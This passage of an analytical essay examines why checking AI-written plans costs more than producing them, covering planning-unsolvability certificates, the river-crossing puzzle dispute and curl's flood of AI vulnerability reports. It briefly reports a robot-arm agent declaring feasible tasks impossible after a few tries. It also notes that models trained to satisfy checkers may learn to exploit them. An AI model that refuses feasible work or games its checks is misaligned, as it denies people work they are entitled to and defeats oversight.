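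Some evidence supports him. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 181 maths problems. GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per prompt when it solved the problems itself and 193 when it checked a much smaller model's answers, and the results were equally accurate. GPT-4o is an old model, and the figures seem to leave out the smaller model's tokens, so this only illustrates that checking can take fewer tokens than solving. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger gap between producing and checking answers in a biology task about which stretches of a genetic sequence could code for a protein. The models almost never produced a valid answer, but several could tell valid answers from invalid ones.

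Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. One of his reasons is that a more capable writer can produce many more documents with little extra effort, whereas someone has to apply a better checker to each document separately. This seems unconvincing where the checker is also a program, because running it once per plan may take no more compute than running the writer once. His other, stronger reason is that people who benefit from plausible documents can keep using unreliable models, however good the best ones become.

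Another problem, raised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), is that AI systems may share blind spots. If the model that checks a plan makes the same false assumption as the model that wrote it, its approval may make people more confident but is little evidence that the plan will work. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. In its economic model, the cost of automating work keeps falling, but human time and slow feedback from the world limit how far the cost of checking can fall.

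A tick on a checklist also doesn't show what kind of check the model made. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that repeating a whole calculation provides different evidence from judging whether an answer looks plausible. A model could tick "the schedule is realistic" after doing either.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A good checker must be accurate, use much less computation than the writer, and be robust, so that a model trained to satisfy it can't get false claims past it. According to the paper, such checkers exist only where formal rules determine what is correct, as with proofs, running code and games. A less reliable checker can still help filter out bad plans. But if developers train models to satisfy it, its approval will gradually become weaker evidence that a plan works, because the models may learn to exploit its mistakes.

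Cunningham thinks properties that depend on human judgement take little effort to check, while those that depend on facts in the world take a lot. His argument is strongest for plans when everything needed for the check is in the text or a reliable database. A model can compare 190 pairs of steps without getting tired, and with access to the ropeway's timetable it can check the last departure in seconds. It can't determine how firm the ground is if nobody has surveyed it, or whether a diet works before anyone has followed it.

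Suppose a reviewer spends 90 minutes of the two-hour review reading and comparing steps, and the other 30 on phone calls and visits. If an AI did all the reading and comparing perfectly and instantly, each writer would need 10 reviewers instead of 40. Faster reading could not reduce that number further, because the calls and visits would still take 30 minutes.

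## Why is it harder to show that no plan works than that one plan fails?

One decisive fault refutes a plan, but it doesn't show that the task is infeasible. A single valid plan for getting the package to London would show that the task is feasible, even if a hundred earlier plans had failed. Proving that it can't be done means ruling out every possible plan, including the ones nobody has thought of.

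### How many plans are there to rule out?

The delivery without a road has infinitely many executable plans, because the driver can load and unload the package in Paris any number of times. But showing that none of them works doesn't require checking each one. If a plan returns to an earlier state, removing the steps in between gives a shorter plan with the same result. So if a task has a valid plan, it also has one that never visits the same state twice. With six states, that plan has at most five steps.

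It is easier still to check that neither of the two reachable states is a goal state. The same kind of check works for any small task, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the task's description. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million states. A hundred allow about $10^{30}$, and a computer examining a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

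Planning programs have much faster methods for many tasks, but probably not for all. Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in classical planning, where the planner knows the whole starting state and every action has one certain outcome. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in this class, because a program can quickly translate any other PSPACE problem into a question about whether a plan exists.

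A program can search $10^{30}$ states with a moderate amount of memory by looking for halfway points. To find out whether one state can lead to another within 64 steps, it tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether each half can be completed within 32 steps. It splits those halves in the same way, down to single steps. At each level it only has to store the states it is currently trying, and it can reuse that memory for the next candidates. With a hundred facts there are about a hundred levels, so the program needs very little memory but an enormous amount of time.

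A program that can always decide whether a plan exists must return "no" as well as "yes", so in the worst case unsolvability is no harder to decide than solvability. But when the answer is "yes", the program can output the plan for others to check, whereas when it is "no", most planning programs just print a message such as "no solution found", which a program with a bug might also print.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that a plan is usually short and is itself evidence that the task can be solved, since anyone can check it by executing the steps. Evidence that a task is unsolvable can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP = PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe the two are different. If every unsolvable task had short evidence that was quick to check, unsolvability would belong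 to NP. Recognising unsolvable tasks is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so all of PSPACE would then belong to NP.

Some plans are also exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Twenty disks need over a million moves, although the puzzle's description fits in a few lines. People rarely need plans that long, but showing that no short plan works can still require a very long proof.

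### A set of states that no action leaves

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced a kind of evidence that a task is unsolvable, which a separate program can check. They wrote in a shorter account, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018), that users otherwise had to "trust the planner blindly" when it declared a task unsolvable.

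An inductive certificate is a set of states $C$ with three properties:

1. The starting state is in the set: $s_0 \in C$.
2. No action leads out of the set: if $s \in C$ and action $a$ is possible in $s$, then $\gamma(s, a) \in C$.
3. The set contains no goal state: $C \cap G = \emptyset$.

Every plan starts inside the set, and no step can leave it, so no plan of any length reaches a goal.

In the gripper task of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a robot starts with neither gripper free and neither holding a ball. It can move between rooms, pick up a ball, or drop one. This task has a very short certificate. Let $C$ be the set of all states in which neither gripper is free, neither holds a ball, and every ball is where it started.

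The starting state is in $C$ by definition. Moving to another room changes only the robot's position, so the new state is also in $C$. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, so the robot cannot do it in any state in $C$. Dropping a ball requires a gripper that holds one, so the robot cannot do that either. No ball moves, but the goal requires at least one ball to be somewhere else, so $C$ contains no goal state.

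All the conditions in the description of $C$ are necessary. Without the condition that neither gripper holds a ball, the robot could leave the set by dropping a ball to free a gripper. Without the condition about where the balls are, the set would include goal states.

The proof is as short for four million balls as for four, because it checks each kind of action against a description of the set instead of going through the states. The set can also include states that the robot can't reach. If the goal includes moving ball 1, we only have to require that ball 1 is where it started, and can let the other balls be anywhere. With 20 balls and two rooms, this set has about a million states, although the robot can reach only two of them. Eriksson (2019) explains in *Certifying Planning Systems* that a checker might have to repeat the whole search to confirm that a set contains exactly the reachable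 states, whereas confirming that no action leads out of a larger set can be much quicker.

Eriksson also proves that every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, since the set of all reachable states always qualifies. But some of these sets have no short description, so the certificate can still be enormous. Eriksson therefore developed certificates that combine several simpler sets, and a proof system for showing step by step that groups of states can't be part of any solution. In the 2017 experiments, producing certificates added tolerable work for the planner, and checking them was practical. For the later experiments, Eriksson allowed the planners 30 minutes per task and the checkers four hours.

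The short proof probably isn't the only reason models recognised the gripper task more often than the others. Removing the only truck from the destination city also allows a short proof, since trucks can't enter from other cities, so a package that arrives by plane can never leave the airport. But the models usually missed such tasks.

### When actions take time

Wang and Abdulaziz deal with tasks in which actions have durations and can overlap. In their example, someone has to mend a fuse in a dark cellar by the light of a match. Suppose the only match burns for 8 seconds and the repair takes 10. Lighting the match and then mending the fuse is the right order, but no starting times make the plan work. There are infinitely many possible starting times, so a program can't rule them out one by one.

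Wang and Abdulaziz's system translates the planning task into timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. An existing program then searches for a way to reach the goal, and if it finds none, it produces a certificate that a separate checker can confirm. The certificate is about the automata, so a mistake in the translation could lead to a correct proof about the wrong problem. They therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the translation is correct.

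No proof assistant can confirm that the original list of actions is complete, which is the main difficulty outside formal planning. A plan depends only on the actions it uses, so a plan to drive a package to London still works if someone forgot to list a ferry. But a proof that no plan can get the package there may no longer hold, because the ferry might get it there. To show that a task is infeasible in the real world, a reviewer has to know what the people involved could do beyond the listed actions.

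### A limit on every plan

Suppose a company wants to move 40 terabytes of data to another office within 48 hours, over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second. Forty terabytes is $40 \times 10^{12} \times 8 = 3.2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so the transfer takes at least

$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bits}}{10^9\ \text{bits per second}} = 320{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 88.9\ \text{hours}.$$

The link can carry at most 21.6 terabytes in 48 hours. A language model may write a plan that splits the data into parallel streams, runs the largest ones at night and retries any that fail. Because the data exceeds the link's capacity, the reviewer can reject this plan without reading it, along with every revision that sends the same data over the same link. But if the reviewer rejects the plan because it schedules two streams for the same server, that refutes only this version. The model can fix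 the schedule in seconds, and the next version will need another review.

If a full review takes two hours, as assumed earlier, reviewing 50 versions takes up to 100 hours. The calculation takes a minute and rules out all 50. Yang and Wang's impossible beams and turbine disks had the same kind of limit, which no design detail could get around.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, turn this sort of argument into certificates. They extend the idea of a set that no action leaves to pairs of a state and a cost, which allows them to prove that no plan costs less than a given amount. Here the cost is time. Let $d$ be the number of terabytes delivered after $t$ hours. The link carries at most 0.45 terabytes an hour, so

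$$d \le 0.45\,t.$$

The inequality is true at the start, when both sides are zero. Sending data for an hour adds at most 0.45 to the left side and exactly 0.45 to the right. Any other action takes time without delivering data, so the inequality remains true. No sequence of these actions can deliver all 40 terabytes within 48 hours, because $d$ would then be 40 while the right side would be at most 21.6.

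### "But what if we compress it?"

The proposer may reply that the company could compress the data. That would work if the files shrank to 54% of their original size and compression didn't take too long. Plain text logs may well shrink that much, but most video files barely shrink because they are already compressed. To rule out compression, the reviewer has to find out what the files contain and perhaps compress a sample. Even then, the reviewer would have good evidence but not proof, because no program can work out for every file how much the best possible method would shrink it.

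Next, the proposer may suggest adding a second link of the same speed. The transfer would take 44.4 hours over two links, so the reviewer has to check whether a provider can install another one in time and whether the disks at both ends can read and write fast enough.

Or a courier could take the data on disks. Four 10-terabyte disks that each read and write at 250 megabytes per second would take about 11 hours to fill in parallel. Copying the data off them at the other office would take another 11 hours, which leaves nearly 26 hours for the journey. This plan doesn't depend on the speed of the link, so to reject it, the reviewer has to consider how many disks the company can get, how fast they are, and how a courier could travel. The company could also send half of the data over the link while a courier carried the rest, so ruling out each method on its own isn't enough.

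The original calculation is still correct, but it applies only to plans that send all the data, uncompressed, over one link. Each reply adds plans that the reviewer has to rule out, and the new ones may have no limit that is as easy to calculate. Whoever has the burden of proof in an organisation may therefore have far more work than the other side.

A reviewer can keep this work manageable by stating the limit along with its conditions, for example, "Over a single 1-gigabit link, 40 terabytes of uncompressed data will take at least 88.9 hours." Anyone who still thinks the deadline is achievable then has to say which condition they would change. If they say they can have a second link by Tuesday, the reviewer can check that with a phone call.

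### Naming the obstacle

A proof that no plan exists may be of little use to the person who asked for a plan. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) note in *Why Couldn't You do that?* that certificates of unsolvability are designed for programs to check, not for people to understand. The researchers instead explain infeasibility by naming a step that any plan would need but that can't be achieved. In their example, a user asks for a taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking system replies that this isn't possible and recommends two taxis. A useful explanation is that the taxi would have to hold three passengers at some point, but new city regulations allow only two.

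An unsolvable task has no valid plans, so a program can't find the necessary steps by looking at what the valid plans have in common. Sreedharan and colleagues get around this by ignoring some facts until the task becomes solvable. Suppose a rover can't reach its destination because rocks are in the way. If the program ignores the rocks, it can work out which places every valid route must pass through. Then it puts the rocks back and finds the first of these places that the rover can no longer reach. The explanation consists of that place and the relevant rocks.

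The method works because leaving out obstacles in this way never makes a task harder. Every plan that works with the rocks also works without them, so if the rover has to pass through a place in the simplified task, it also has to in the real one. For the same reason, if a simplified task is unsolvable, so is the original. The data-transfer calculation uses the same principle, since it leaves out everything except the amount of data and the time.

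These explanations hold only if the step is necessary. If the four friends don't mind travelling separately, the taxi could make several trips and would never have to hold three passengers.

### Six pairs and a boat with three seats

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle. Some of the puzzles were unsolvable. The paper reported that the models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles reached a certain size. In one kind of puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more.

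With three seats, six or more pairs can't cross. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, had already proved this for an older version of the puzzle with married couples. In the six-pair case, whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. All six agents start on the left bank and the boat can take at most three of them at once, so at least three pairs remain on the left after the first crossing that splits the agents up.

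Someone then has to bring the boat back. All the agents on the right can return, which puts all six agents on the left again. The only other return that keeps everyone in pairs is for one pair to go back, which puts at least four pairs on the left. If one pair then crosses, at least three pairs are again left behind. The agents on the left can't all cross together, because there are at least four of them and only three seats, so the last agents never get across.

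With five pairs, the first split can leave only two pairs on the left. One pair then brings the boat back. This puts three agents on the left, and the boat can hold all three.

Efimova begins the proof by ignoring who belongs to whom and counting only how many people of each kind are on each bank. Any solution to the original puzzle would also solve this simpler one. With six pairs and three seats, only 17 arrangements of people and boat can occur, and none of them has everyone on the right bank. These 17 arrangements form an inductive certificate, though Efimova doesn't call them that.

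*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the best-known reply to Apple, correctly objected that models had received zero scores on puzzles with no solution. It is a poor source, because its author, Alex Lawsen, later said it was a joke full of errors, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) made the same criticism, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed the limits of three pairs for two seats and five pairs for three.

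The reply also claimed that the models had lost points for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. Apple's results don't show whether any of them did. The researchers asked for a list of moves and analysed only answers in that format, so they may have excluded any answer that simply said the crossing was impossible.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limit the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They argue their conclusion still holds because most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This defence is fair for the models they tested, since the unsolvable puzzles can't explain failures on solvable ones. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs. With a four-seat boat, which is always large enough, the model reliably got even 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four and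 five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

Apple's simulator could check every move in an answer, but it could not detect that a puzzle had no solution. A model that failed with five pairs and a model that failed with six would both have received a zero, although only the five-pair puzzle could be solved. The six-pair puzzle has so few possible states that an exhaustive search would have shown almost instantly that it was unsolvable, but the researchers apparently did not run a separate test for solvability.

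### When the experts are wrong about a limit

Sometimes a widespread belief that something is impossible has no proof behind it and turns out to be wrong. This happened with multiplication. The method children learn at school takes about $n^2$ steps to multiply two $n$-digit numbers. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, but in 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that did.

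In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that two $n$-digit numbers could be multiplied in about $n \log n$ steps, and Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this half a century later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. For million-digit numbers, $n^2$ is a trillion and $n \log n$ is about 20 million (with base-2 logarithms). Most experts thought $n \log n$ was the best possible, as David Harvey explained in a note in October 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, which Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse".

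The experts had good reasons for their belief, since many able people had looked for a faster method and failed to find one. But they had no proof that covered every possible algorithm. The robot-arm agent called tasks impossible after a few failed attempts. The experts' evidence was much stronger, but it also consisted of failed attempts. The 88.9-hour minimum for the data transfer, however, follows from the link's speed and the amount of data, so it applies even to plans that nobody has tried.

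So when someone says that a plan can't work, it helps to ask whether they have calculated a limit or only know that nobody has managed it. The second reason can still be enough for a practical decision. In September 2026, a manager could sensibly have turned down a project that depended on beating $n \log n$ by the end of the year, but would have been wrong to say that no such algorithm could exist.

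## What happens to the people who review these plans?

A manager who turns down a project because nobody has ever done anything like it may get a rebuttal within minutes, since a language model can write one on request. *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, a blog post by a software engineer, describes what it is like to have to answer. When colleagues who had done no research suggested changes to the engineer's designs, the engineer used to ask them to show how the change would solve a particular problem and whether it would fit the timetable. Often they dropped the idea, but sometimes they did the research and made a good case for the change.

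The engineer writes that the colleague will now often upload a few documents to a model and ask it to make the case. The result is long and covers the themes an expert would expect, so the engineer has to read it carefully to find the factual errors and the gaps in the argument. If the engineer lists them, the colleague can paste the list into the model and ask it to defend the original point, which produces another document to review. With the earlier illustrative figures of 3 minutes to get a plan and 2 hours to review it, five rounds would take the colleague 15 minutes and the engineer 10 hours.

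An anonymous forum post, *Has your upper management been one-shotted by AI hype?*, describes the same thing happening between engineers and their managers. An engineer says something won't work, the manager asks the coding tool Cursor, and the engineer then has to review the solution it generates. The poster thinks this also damages trust, because the engineers feel their managers value the tool's output above their judgment. Both accounts are anecdotes from reviewers. The proposers might describe the exchanges differently, and some of them may have been right.

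An expert in this position could start to look obstructive. Suppose the expert rejects the delivery plan because there is no road. The model suggests a ferry, the expert replies that the ferry doesn't carry trucks, and the model suggests moving the package to a van. A manager sees a proposer who has answered every objection and an expert who keeps finding new ones. The exchange is useful if the delivery is possible, because each objection removes a fault and a later version may work. But if the delivery is impossible, the exchange can go on forever, and the first few rounds look the same in both cases. To end the exchange, the expert has to argue that no version can work, which is much harder than finding one fault.

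### Do people notice when a plan is flawed?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well ordinary users judge a model's plans. In the study, 248 people used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying off a credit card. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others saw them as the model had written them. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

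Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one, depending on the task and the group. Both rates averaged about 87%, so a participant's trust was no evidence that a plan was correct.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because the assistant sometimes made up for a plan's faults while carrying it out. It completed the credit card task correctly in 72% to 78% of cases despite the flawed plan. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step, although the software could carry out only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, but 80% to 89% of participants trusted it. More than half still trusted the result after the assistant carried out the plan. This fault depended on a technical rule, so people might be better at spotting a more familiar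 one, such as a missing road.

Letting people edit the plans helped little. The success rate on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, but the average quality of the three correct plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 because some participants made them worse. The participants were online workers earning about £8 an hour plus a few pence for each good plan, and someone responsible for a real budget would probably take more care. Even so, the result shows that a human check can make a plan worse.

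Reviewers can also object to correct work. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to maths, factual and logic problems. Each solution appeared in six formats. One was a plain series of steps, another began with a plan and then carried it out, and a third split the problem into smaller ones. The researchers inserted a single error into some solutions, and the participants had to pick out the faulty step or say there was none. The table gives the results for these three formats.

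| Format | Participants who preferred it | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The plan format was the most popular, but participants flagged more correct solutions as wrong when using it than when using plain steps. This is a different mistake from approving a bad plan, which the figures on located errors come closer to measuring. Those figures, however, combine people who missed the error with people who noticed something wrong but blamed the wrong step.

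The samples are very small. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 5 mistakes in 26 trials for the plan format and 2 in 26 for plain steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The popularity of the plan format rests on 13 people against 11. The gap in locating errors is less likely to be due to chance, but that result still needs repeating with more people. The "plans" were also outlines of a calculation, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a project schedule.

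If the result does carry over, reviewers would have a harder time in exchanges with a proposer. When a reviewer objects to the wrong step, the model can correctly refute the objection, and the plan then looks stronger even though its real fault remains.

### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes about the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). The term, for which she cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, means the time and mental effort people spend checking whether an AI's output is accurate and appropriate. She compares the job to supervising a very fast intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for the consequences. The person who checks the work remains responsible for it but did not make the decisions in it. The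 cognitive engineer David Woods described this problem in automated systems in 1985.

Feigh gives several reasons why checking is tiring. Writers usually know when they have finished, but checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious point at which to stop. If they find an error, they have to correct it and check again, and if they find nothing, the time can feel wasted. People who use a generally reliable system may also gradually become less vigilant. In airport security, inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones.

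This last effect matters for plans because better models make bad plans rarer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad plans when a third of all plans are bad, but only 50% when 2% are bad. Out of 1,000 plans, about 67 bad ones get past the reviewer in the first case and 10 in the second. The better model still leads to fewer failures, even though the reviewer is much less attentive. But at two hours per plan, the reviewer spends 2,000 hours to catch 10 bad plans, and an employer might well question whether the reviews are worth the money.

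Feigh also cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Those tools are far behind the ones available now, so the figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them. Other studies she cites found productivity gains in office work. She concludes that the research doesn't establish a universal verification "tax", but does show that drafting speed is an incomplete measure of productivity.

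*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, goes well beyond what she wrote by presenting her argument as a claim that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains. It also mentions a Stanford survey on "workslop", AI-written reports and memos that look passable but create more work for the people who receive them. The article gives no sample size or percentages for the survey, so it is weak evidence of how common workslop is.

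### Security reports to the curl project

The best-documented case of reviewers under this kind of pressure comes from software security. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars and other devices contain up to 30 billion copies. Anyone can report a vulnerability, which is a fault that an attacker could exploit. Such a report resembles a plan because it lists steps that supposedly let an attacker achieve a goal, such as crashing the program. The maintainers have to find out whether the steps work. To reject a report, they only have to show that the attack it describes fails, which is easier than proving a task impossible.

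*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that claimed a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included steps to reproduce the attack and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report because he was still inexperienced with such reports. A search for the function's name would have revealed the problem in seconds, but the debugger output made it look as though somebody had already seen the crash.

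Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each vulnerability report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About 5% of that year's reports were genuine, so even at the low end of his estimate, the team worked about 30 hours for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the previous week.

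About 20% of the reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop". In his weekly email of December 20, 2024, he put the share at roughly 7%. He suspected AI in many of the other bad reports, but couldn't be sure. AI slop alone doesn't account for the low share of valid reports, because three quarters of the submissions were neither obvious slop nor genuine vulnerabilities.

The project paid for valid reports, from \$500 for a minor vulnerability to \$10,000 for a critical one. This bug bounty had worked well for years, and by July 2025 it had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over \$90,000. But Stenberg came to believe that the money was attracting people who asked a model to find a problem and sent in whatever it wrote. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting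 it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

### What happened after the bounty ended

Within days Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. In April he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, the volume of reports had doubled again, but the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15% or 16%. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones and with the results of a scan by Anthropic in November.

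| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI-written reports became common | not given | about 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Spring 2026 | roughly double the previous volume | 15–16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The tools were improving around the time the bounty ended, and better models seem a more likely explanation for the better reports than the end of payments. People with nothing to gain have less reason to send in nonsense, but the volume rose after the payments stopped, so money can't have been the main reason people sent reports. The project changed too many things at once for anyone to separate the causes.

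Reviewing did not take less work as the reports improved. In his slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg described the reports as "Easy to generate, hard to process". Each takes hours to days to assess, and the higher-quality ones take longer. This fits the earlier cost model. A maintainer can dismiss a reported attack on a nonexistent function as soon as a search fails to find the function, but must fully understand an accurate report before deciding how serious it is. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) also complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and that many repeat themselves several times.

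The slides quote a calculation by Contrast Security about a similar problem, reviewing the findings of an AI scan. The scan covered a large business application, cost \$315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company prices at \$128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, and its half-hour figure may be wrong. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

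The curl team was under so much pressure that it refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days. They went back to reviewing new features, improving the documentation and working on parts of the code they had neglected. The hours spent per report don't measure this lost work, because a project can keep up with its reviews and still make little progress on anything else. Stenberg knew of no harm to users from the pause but said it was too early to be certain.

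Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 24 that about ten new reports a day had been arriving at one point. The project then moved all but the most serious reports into the open, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the volume of reports was the only reason for the change and that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it.

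### When the proposer is right

The engineer who wrote about the "hell loop" now refuses to engage with AI-written arguments that nobody has researched. Stenberg thinks curl can't do that, because many of the reports are correct. Curl would leave users exposed if it ignored a real vulnerability because a model found it.

The strongest example came from Anthropic, which found and reported a vulnerability that curl rated HIGH, the first since 2023, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 14. The flaw was serious enough that the project moved its next release forward by several weeks. Stenberg says that every report of the previous few months involved AI to some extent, so a model presumably helped to find this one. A team that dismissed AI-assisted reports on principle would have missed the most important one of the year. Stenberg also said in a February talk that AI tools had helped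 him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

Curl then joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which soon sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were real bugs but posed no security risk, and three were not bugs. The remaining report described correct code as the mistake, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

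Only 11% of the scanner's claims were right about security, but 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. The model's assessments therefore differed from the maintainers' mostly on whether a problem mattered. Many recent reports describe combinations of options that produce an unexpected result but that no real user is likely to try. In planning terms, the steps are executable but don't reach the goal of harming someone. Reviewers need to know how people use curl to judge this, and running the steps again doesn't help.

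The 11% also depends on how strict the reviewers are. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, and Stenberg had announced that he personally aimed to reject more of them. He has a good reason, since an official warning about a harmless fault creates work for everyone who uses the software. But a team that is short of time has a motive to raise its standards even when it shouldn't, and someone whose report it rejects can't easily tell whether the higher standard is justified.

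Mistaken rejections are also harder to discover than mistaken approvals. A bad plan fails visibly once it is approved and tried, but nobody carries out a rejected plan, so a reviewer who rejects a good one may never learn of the mistake and may keep making it. An expert whose rejections are never overridden can therefore seem to have a perfect record. Kolmogorov learned that his conjecture about multiplication was wrong only because a student looked for a faster method anyway.

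### Who should have to prove it?

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on proposers is that they can often supply evidence with very little effort. Security researchers used to work hard to produce a demonstration that triggers a fault, but according to Stenberg it now takes "just a prompt or two". If the proposer doesn't provide one, several maintainers may have to build the same demonstration themselves. Proposers also decide how many plans to send, and someone who gets reviews for free has little reason to send one good plan instead of ten doubtful ones.

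Reviewers need evidence they can test. The false HTTP/3 report came with a demonstration and debugger output, which made it more convincing. A demonstration that the maintainers can run on their own machine is much better evidence, because they can see whether it triggers the fault.

However, a proposer can't always get the evidence. The reviewer may be the only one who knows that the budget is already spent or why an old system works the way it does. Requiring proof in advance would block every plan, good or bad, that people can only test by carrying it out, such as the research ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment. It would also favour people with the time and contacts to gather evidence, and an outsider with a correct idea may have neither.

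Reviewers should also have to justify a veto. If "it won't work" is enough to end the discussion, an expert can use it to avoid extra work or to protect a favourite project. Experts' objections are sometimes unsound, and a proposer who used to have no way to question them can now ask a model to assess them. From this point of view, the rebuttals that exhaust reviewers are also a check on them.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every plan alike, when the amount of proof that a plan needs depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan works, $G$ the gain if it does and $L$ the loss if it doesn't. Going ahead is worthwhile on average when

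$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the earlier cost model, an unchecked 20-step plan had a 67% chance of working. If the plan is for a picnic, and a failure would be about as bad as a success would be good, the chance only needs to be above 50%, so the plan can go ahead unless a critic has a specific objection. If the plan is to discharge a hospital patient, and a failure would be 20 times as bad as a success would be good, the threshold is about 95%. A plan that has passed one full review has a 92% chance of working, so it needs to pass a second, which raises the chance to 98%.

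The formula determines how much evidence a plan needs, but not who should gather it. A sensible default is whoever can do so most easily, which may change from one step to the next. For example, the proposer can ask the supplier for a quote, while the reviewer can look up what remains in the budget. Each side can claim that the other could find out more easily, but this arrangement avoids making one person responsible for everything.

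Curl's vulnerability disclosure policy requires reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, and requires the team to explain why it rejects a report. The team doesn't have to prove that the software is safe. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg adds that the maintainers can reassess a rejected report if someone offers "a reasonable and convincing argument". That puts the burden on whoever wants to reopen the case, so rewording the same claim should not be enough.

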